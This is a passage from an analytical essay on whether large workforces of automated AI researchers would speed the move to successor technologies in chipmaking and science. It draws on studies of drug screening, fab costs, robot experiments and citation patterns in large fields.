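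Strong demand can therefore expand the supply of machines faster than the engineer's account suggests, even without an AI breakthrough, but the expansion still takes years. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October, ASML was saying its planned capacity for those years would not fully meet demand. Chip output also grows more slowly than machine sales, because each year's machines join a larger number already in use.

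### When tests predict poorly

If every full trial takes months, researchers have to screen their candidates with faster tests. Drug companies have done this for decades, with poor results. Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation, even though over part of that period new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and testing them became much cheaper.

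Scannell and Bosley (2016) offer an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They model each candidate as having a score on an early test and a true value that becomes known only later, for example in clinical trials. The correlation between the two, ρ, measures how well the test predicts the true value, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. They find that when good candidates are rare, raising ρ by 0.1 often helps more than testing ten times as many candidates.

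A simplified version of the model gives the same result. Suppose scores and true values both follow bell curves, and researchers pick the candidate with the best score. Its expected true value is

ρ × (expected best score)

in standard deviations above the average.

| Candidates tested | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
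| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

Testing a hundred candidates with a test that has a ρ of 0.8 gives a slightly better result than testing a million with one that has a ρ of 0.4. A huge workforce would therefore mostly waste its time generating candidates for a poor test, but it could be very valuable if it improved the test.

Adding more tests is a weaker remedy. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a single test with a ρ of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 that researchers screen. With three tests in a row, each with a ρ of 0.6, researchers must screen 70 candidates for each good one, and more of the candidates that pass turn out to be bad. A second test can make decisions worse if its results mostly repeat those of the first and barely predict the final outcome.

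Their account of drug development is a hypothesis. Stricter standards and better existing drugs could also explain some of the rising cost, and companies rarely know the ρ of their tests. No one has shown that chipmaking tests predict as poorly as drug tests. But tests are likely to predict less well for a successor technology than for a refinement of an existing one. Engineers have spent years learning which measurements on a finFET predict its yield, and they can't have that experience with a device that no factory has made in volume.

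### Simulations and parallel lines

Simulation could reduce the number of physical trials. IT-Online reports that TSMC uses Nvidia software that makes chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times faster on average. It also reports a 20 to 50 percent improvement in cost or time for computational lithography, which calculates the patterns for masks. Both figures are for products that Nvidia sells, and neither measures accuracy. If a simulation predicts poorly, running it faster screens more candidates but does not make the screening more reliable.

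Automated researchers might also make the simulations more accurate by comparing each one with results from the wafers and correcting the model. The Samsung engineer doubts that simulation could replace wafers, because that would take nearly perfect physics at the nanometer scale. But even if better predictions eliminated only two of every three physical cycles, the work would take about a third of the time.

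Engineers can also learn more from each wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, Rapidus feeds data on every wafer into AI models, which it expects will help it improve yields faster. Factories already collect far more measurements than people can study closely, so abundant AI analysis is useful here. The benefit should become measurable when Rapidus begins production.

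More production lines would shorten the wait for rare faults to appear. If a fault affects one wafer in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 wafers for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A line that finishes 100 wafers a day takes 30 days to make that many, while four such lines take about a week. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* suggests that TSMC may learn faster because it is starting production in several factories at once and a shared control system lets all of them adopt a fix found in one. But extra lines don't make the first wafer finish any sooner, and each one is very expensive.

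### Robots that run experiments

With robots, AI could take over physical work as well as analysis. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents their own two-armed robots and let them improve the programs that controlled the arms. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into a target position (Push-T) and inserting pins into small holes. The agents tested different ideas at the same time and copied successful code from each other.

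| Task | One agent and robot | Eight agents and robots | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | about 2.5 times |
| Inserting pins | more than 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | more than 2.2 times |

These speed-ups correspond to a λ (the exponent that measures how well work divides among researchers) of roughly 0.4, even though the number of robots grew along with the number of agents. Xiao and colleagues found that each robot stood idle more of the time in larger teams because the agents spent more time summarizing each other's work. The amount of text the agents used also grew faster than the number of agents.

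The agents' thinking time therefore partly limited the pace of these experiments, and faster agents would have kept the robots busier. In a chip factory, by contrast, engineers wait for wafers. Each robot trial was also short, and the system could reset itself and judge the result automatically. People had first helped the agents build that system by providing a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and feedback on the results. For most new technologies, creating a quick and trustworthy test may be much of the work.

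*ENPIRE* also gives a small example of the limits of simulation. Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents on Push-T. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on real robots, where friction and small movements vary from one trial to the next.

Automated laboratories apply the same idea to chemistry and materials. Xiao and colleagues note that earlier "robot scientists" could go from a hypothesis to an experiment on real equipment, but they were limited to a fixed apparatus and did not write their own tools. Agents that can write their own tools could use a laboratory more flexibly, and laboratories that run day and night could test far more materials.

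New materials must also move from the laboratory into a factory. Panaman (2025), in *Bridging the lab-to-fab gap accelerates semiconductor innovation and commercialization*, writes that a new material usually takes multiple years to go from a university paper to widespread use. Laboratory staff can adjust a process over days or weeks, but a factory needs results in seconds, so the move often requires a complete redesign. Panaman works for a company that sells help with this step and has an interest in stressing its difficulty. Still, if laboratory samples predict factory performance poorly, an automated laboratory that makes a hundred times as many of them will face the problem Scannell and Bosley describe.

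### Who pays for a full-scale trial

A leading-edge chip factory costs $10–25 billion, by the Samsung engineer's figures, so testing several successors at full scale would be very expensive. David Fried of Lam Research, which makes chip equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that manufacturers should be certain a major transition will last at least a few generations before they make it. If a new structure has to last three generations of two years each to repay its cost, a company will not want to replace it for six years, however quickly researchers can supply a successor.

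The companies also tend to make the same choice. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all decided to follow the finFET with a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel, although they used different names for it and planned to introduce it at different times. Their heavy spending on the same successor protects the industry against a single company's mistakes, but does little to protect it if they have all chosen the wrong design.

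Cheap research labor would lower the cost of a trial by the share that now goes to researchers. Suppose a trial costs $20 billion and an industry can spend $60 billion, enough for three. If labor is 10 percent of the cost and becomes free, the industry still can't afford a fourth trial. If labor is half the cost, the industry can run six trials, and if it is 90 percent, thirty. Labor's share is probably closer to 10 percent in full-scale hardware trials, where most of the money goes to buildings, machines and wafers. It may be closer to 90 percent in early laboratory work.

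Researchers could have a greater effect by making investors more confident. If a trial costs $20 billion and a success would earn the company $50 billion, the trial is worthwhile only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of success. A company would therefore test none of four candidates that each had a 25 percent chance. If cheap analysis and small experiments could raise the estimate for one candidate to 50 percent, the company would have reason to build it. TSMC spent more than ten years gaining confidence in nanosheets, and more researchers might have gathered some of the evidence sooner. But some faults appear only when a factory makes a thousand wafers a day, and companies will remain uncertain about those until somebody pays for the factory.

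Governments can pay for trials that would be unprofitable for a single company. If the same successor were worth $200 billion to a whole economy, a trial would be worthwhile even if its chance of success were just over 10 percent. Shared research lines, which Panaman recommends, reduce the cost by letting several companies test their ideas on the same machines.

Rapidus is one state-backed attempt, although Japan is paying for a new producer of a known design. Rapidus got its process from IBM, so it did not have to find or choose a successor technology. The dates below come from Converge Digest and two Tom's Hardware articles, one on the company's roadmap and one titled *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*.

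| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | IBM announces its 2-nanometer nanosheet process |
| December 2022 | IBM and Rapidus agree to work together |
| September 2023 | Construction of the factory begins |
| December 2024 | The first EUV machine arrives |
| July 2025 | The first transistors work |
| Second half of fiscal 2027 | Planned start of production |
| 2028 | Planned full-scale production |

Rapidus started with a working design but still expects to need about four years from the start of construction to the start of production, with more than half of that time coming after the first transistors worked. Some of the earlier time went to training more than 150 engineers, who traveled to New York to learn the process from IBM. An automated researcher would have to learn the process only once and could then be copied.

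Construction time can also be shortened. TweakTown reports that TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, was built in two years by crews working in shifts around the clock, while such plants regularly take three years or more. Builders rather than researchers saved that time, so capable robots might do the same elsewhere.

The supply of chipmaking equipment lags behind spending. ASML raised its 2026 sales forecast from €34–39 billion at the start of the year to €43–45 billion by July, but its extra EUV capacity would not arrive until 2027. In a boom like this, a chipmaker that wants to test a successor technology has to take machines away from products that customers are waiting for. Futurum Group puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, and at that price every thousand test wafers displace $20–30 million in sales. Demand from AI companies is raising the cost of these tests while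 their products make the research cheaper.

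## What more researchers would do to the old paradigm

A company with 100,000 automated researchers would probably put most of them to work on the approach that already earns its money. They might find unexpected improvements, which would postpone the need for a successor, or use up the remaining improvements sooner, which would make the need more urgent.

### An earlier successor and a longer plateau

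Suppose the old approach has ten years of gains left at today's pace. A successor needs two years of search and eight years of physical development, and work on it starts now. It will be ready in year 10, just as the old approach's gains run out, so there is no gap in progress.

A large automated workforce then achieves the old approach's remaining gains in two years and makes the search almost instant, but physical development still takes eight years. The successor arrives in year 8, two years earlier than before, but the field has made no progress since year 2. The length of this plateau is

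plateau = search + development − time until the old gains run out

or zero if the result is negative. Without the extra labor it is 2 + 8 − 10 = 0 years, and with it 0 + 8 − 2 = 6 years. The plateau shrinks if development also gets faster:

| Years of development | Successor arrives | Length of plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Year 8 | 6 years |
| 6 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| 4 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| 2 | Year 2 | none |

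The workforce made the old approach improve five times as fast, so it has to make the successor's development four times as fast to close the gap. That may be possible for a purely software successor, but it is much harder when each test requires waiting months for a wafer.

The plateau does not make anyone worse off than they would have been without the extra labor. In year 5, the ordinary field has half of the remaining gains and the field with the large workforce has all of them. But investors who got used to rapid progress might leave during the six flat years, when the successor paradigm needs their money most.

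Forethought considers a similar course fairly plausible for AI. In its "bumpy" scenario, AI systems rapidly make their own software about a thousand times more efficient. Progress then slows, and later progress that depends on better chips starts slowly. Forethought expects developers to begin with the improvements that take effect soonest and turn to slower ones as those run out. To avoid a plateau, a company has to start on the slower improvements while the faster ones are still producing gains.

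Many fields start looking for a successor late. If the field in the example starts only when the old approach stalls, in year 10, it gets its successor in year 20, after a ten-year plateau. With the large workforce, the old approach stalls in year 2 and the successor arrives in year 10. The large workforce then brings the successor forward by ten years instead of two, because the old approach stalls sooner and people start looking for an alternative earlier.

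Engineers sometimes look for an alternative to a technology that works well and can still be improved, for instance because they foresee that it will fail under conditions that do not exist yet. De Liso (2026), in *Technological paradigms, sailing-ship effect, presumptive anomaly*, reviews the idea of a presumptive anomaly, which explains this behavior. Automated researchers could calculate the limits of current technologies, so that engineers know earlier when they will need a successor.

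### Finding more in the old approach

The calculations so far hold fixed the amount of improvement left in the old approach, but extra researchers may find more. In the field that waits for the old approach to stall, they would have to find a great deal more to delay the successor. If they work through the old gains five times as fast as before, the successor arrives after year 20 only if the old approach has more than 60 years of gains left at the original pace, six times what people expected. If they work only twice as fast, anything over 24 years of gains delays the successor past year 20.

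Improvements to the old approach also raise the standard a successor has to beat. If the old approach ends up twice as good as expected and the successor improves by 40 percent a year, the successor needs about two more years to catch up. Chipmakers similarly made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography less urgent by extending deep ultraviolet lithography.

Economists use the term "sailing-ship effect" for the improvement of an old technology under threat from a new one. The name comes from the advances in sail during its roughly 60-year competition with steam in the nineteenth century. Researchers disagree about whether steam caused those advances. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, found statistical support for the effect in this case, but others have found no sign of it in shipping data. Sail may have improved for other reasons, such as better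 materials.

A method that seems to have plateaued may also still have room to improve. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that monitors a language model's training and changes the method along the way. In one run, accuracy stalled at 29.7 percent, then rose to 41.6 percent after the agents used signs such as repetitive behavior to decide what to change. A single run with a small model is weak evidence about the limits of a whole paradigm. But if agents can find gains after a standard method has stalled, a field with many of them may take longer to conclude that it needs a new approach.

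### How antibiotic discovery ran dry

The search for antibiotics is an example of exhaustion. Drug companies used to find antibiotics by testing soil bacteria. According to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*, this worked for about 20 years, until researchers began repeatedly finding compounds they already knew. In the 1960s the industry turned to modifying existing antibiotics, which produced several improved generations but no fundamentally new kinds of molecule.

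The next approach combined genetics with rapid testing of synthetic compounds. *Infection therapy* reports that it yielded no new antibiotics, even after researchers had screened 500,000 compounds. One problem was that laboratory tests missed many of the properties that matter in a drug. A larger workforce would probably have exhausted soil bacteria as a source of antibiotics sooner, without improving the approach that followed.

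Exhaustion was only one cause. Companies also have trouble recovering the cost of new antibiotics, because doctors use them sparingly to slow the spread of resistance. And the old approach was not completely exhausted. About 99 percent of the bacteria in soil and sea samples do not grow under normal laboratory conditions, and researchers who found a way to grow some of them discovered a new antibiotic, teixobactin. Additional researchers would mostly have rediscovered known compounds if they had run the usual tests, but they might have kept the old approach going for years by working on ways to grow bacteria.

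### Why labor goes to the established approach

Work on an established approach gives quick results that are easy to measure, and the tools for it already exist. The economist James March argued more generally in 1991 that organizations that learn from results tend to get better at refining what they know and to neglect the search for alternatives, because the benefits of exploring are uncertain and arrive late (summarized in Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, *Bridging Distant Ideas*, 2026).

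Automated researchers may strengthen this tendency because they work best where a computer can score the result. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that improved training programs without human help. They did so by combining known techniques, and proposed nothing as structurally new as the transformer. A manager who compares teams by gains per month would assign more agents to this kind of work.

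Competition also affects how ambitious companies' research is. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, companies decide how different the ideas they combine should be. Very different ideas are harder to combine but lead to larger innovations, and each innovation earns monopoly profits until another replaces it. AI makes the difficult combinations relatively easier, so companies at first become more ambitious. But AI also speeds up their rivals, and a radical innovation gives those rivals more to build on, so its profits may not last as long. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies prefer smaller innovations. That level is about 80 percent of research tasks in the main simulation and about 25 percent under other assumptions.

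The reversal depends on the assumption that radical innovations open up more opportunities for rivals than modest ones do. Without it, more automation never makes companies less ambitious. Two models by Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues also describe, predict the opposite order, with limited AI favoring incremental research and only very capable AI leading scientists to more novel work. Nobody has tested either prediction on automated researchers.

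AI research itself may show how a successful approach draws researchers in. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) analyzed papers from a large preprint database and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Research involving private companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Those methods went on to produce today's AI systems, so the concentration may have been a good choice, but their success doesn't show what the neglected approaches could have done with the same resources.

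### Large fields and their most-cited papers

The growth of science offers some evidence of what happens when a field gains many researchers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) compares years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many, using about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
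|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1 percent | 9 years | less than 1 year |
| Papers that count as disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Papers among the most disruptive 5 percent | 8.8% | 0.6% |

In the largest fields, the same papers stay at the top year after year. The few new papers that join them do so almost at once, not by gradually gaining readers.

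Chu and Evans suggest two causes. When readers have too many papers to follow, they judge each new one by its relation to famous work, so authors present their ideas as extensions of that work. New ideas also compete for attention, and if they arrive too quickly, none has time to spread through the field. Automated researchers could read every paper, which might remove the first problem. But they could also produce far more ideas, and the people who decide which ones to fund would still have limited time.

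The study does not prove that size caused the slower turnover. Fields usually age as they grow, and a strong set of founding papers may allow a field to grow large. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans adjust for differences between subjects and calendar years and find that a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, a little over a third of the difference in the table. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out the founding-paper explanation.

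They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering, the largest field. When the field published ten times as many papers, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top papers. This small change shows that new scientists with different habits are not the only cause of the pattern.

The evidence on disruption is weaker. The measure looks at later papers that cite a given paper or the works in its reference list:

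disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i papers cite only the given paper, j cite both it and its references, and k cite only its references. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that longer reference lists increase k and so push the result toward zero. Articles in the journal *Nature* had 7 references on average in 1970 and 51 in 2020. If i is 10, j is 5 and k rises from 15 to 85, disruption falls from 0.17 to 0.05, although the paper still has 15 citations.

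This could explain much of the fall from 8.8 to 0.6 percent. It matters less for the fall from 49 to 13 percent, because a paper counts as disruptive whenever i is greater than j, whatever k is. But habits such as citing one's own earlier work can increase j. After correcting for several such problems, Petersen and colleagues found that disruption rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

*The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) found the same slower turnover of top papers in a different database, so the finding does not depend on this measure. The paper also simulates a growing literature in which authors sometimes find papers at random but mostly cite ones that are already popular. Growth alone was enough to keep old papers at the top in this simulation, so it could be the cause of the slower turnover, though this doesn't prove that it is.

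A field can also progress rapidly while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. A 1976 paper on measuring amounts of protein has been the most-cited article in molecular biology since 1982, yet few people would call the field stagnant. Scientists can keep using a laboratory method while their theories change completely.

### AI tools and the range of topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

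To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space. They took 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the center of each group, and measured the distance from the center to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI work cited each other 22 percent less often, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular topics without building on one another's work.

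The 4.63 percent figure compares equal numbers of papers, so it does not show that science as a whole now covers fewer topics. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, and scientists who publish three times as many papers may cover more topics overall. The measure also depends on the single most distant paper in each sample, although a second measure, of how evenly papers were spread, gave a result in the same direction. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI they studied consisted of older data-analysis tools, which are very different from automated researchers.

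AI papers cluster on topics with plenty of data to analyze, and the availability of data was the best explanation found for this pattern. A topic's popularity and funding seem to matter little. A successor paradigm has little data at first, so researchers who depend on existing data would tend to avoid it.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* by Hill and Stein (2026) describes a case in which AI supplied the missing data. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave scientists structures for many proteins whose shapes nobody had worked out by experiment. Basic research on these proteins then grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early drug development has not shown the same shift so far. Automated researchers might therefore help a neglected approach more by producing its first good datasets and tools than by writing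 more proposals for it.

Individual papers can be more original even while the papers as a group span a narrower range. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) scored the creativity of more than a million papers by combining novelty with citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth. Scientists who used AI as a ready-made tool mostly combined existing knowledge in unusual ways, while those who adapted it to their own problem more often introduced new concepts.

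*When AI Meets Science* (2026), which compared papers from 2004 to 2024, also found that AI-based work concentrated on fewer topics. But *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) cautions that such results describe current tools, and that more capable systems might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods. AI agents also have a narrower range of ideas than human researchers, but a company can decide for itself what the agents work on.

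### One percent of 100,000

If a company assigned one percent of its 100,000 automated researchers to long-shot searches for a successor, it would have the equivalent of a thousand people on the problem. EUV began at NTT with about six people. Progress on the old paradigm would barely slow, because with so many researchers, each one adds little. The table uses an exponent of 0.3 for the number of researchers, the value in Davidson and Houlden's model when computing power is fixed, and assumes that the computing power for each kind of work stays the same.

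| Share seeking a successor | Researchers seeking a successor | Slowdown in improving the old approach | Speed of work on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 19% | 3.2 |

By this estimate, a company could move a tenth of its researchers to successors and lose only 3 percent of its progress on the old approach. Giving up a tenth of its computing power would be harder, since the old approach could use that immediately. Exploring successors therefore takes little away from the old approach when the work is mainly thinking and small trials, but large trials still compete with the old approach for chips or factory time.

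Somebody would also have to assign the thousand researchers. Human scientists can choose to pursue an unfashionable idea, often at some risk to their careers. Copies of an AI system have no careers to protect, so a manager could assign a thousand of them to ideas that will probably fail, but could just as easily reassign them all. If a few managers make all these decisions, a field may lose the stubborn individuals who keep working on an idea when most experts have rejected it.

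A company's managers may also have too little reason to make the assignment. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, companies ignore the benefits their discoveries bring to later inventors, so they choose less ambitious projects than would be best for society. This holds at least when an innovation multiplies the stock of knowledge by less than about 2.7. As with full-scale hardware trials, governments could pay instead if they had access to the researchers and enough computing power.

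Whoever assigns the researchers has to tolerate poor early results. In the earlier example, a hundred teams each work for two years with a 1 percent chance of success, and at least one succeeds 63 percent of the time. If managers review the projects every year and each review has a 20 percent chance of ending a project that would have worked, the figure falls to 47 percent. With reviews every three months, it falls to 15 percent. Managers could avoid this by promising every team the full two years, but they would have to keep funding about 99 approaches that will fail, while the same researchers and chips could be producing measurable gains elsewhere.
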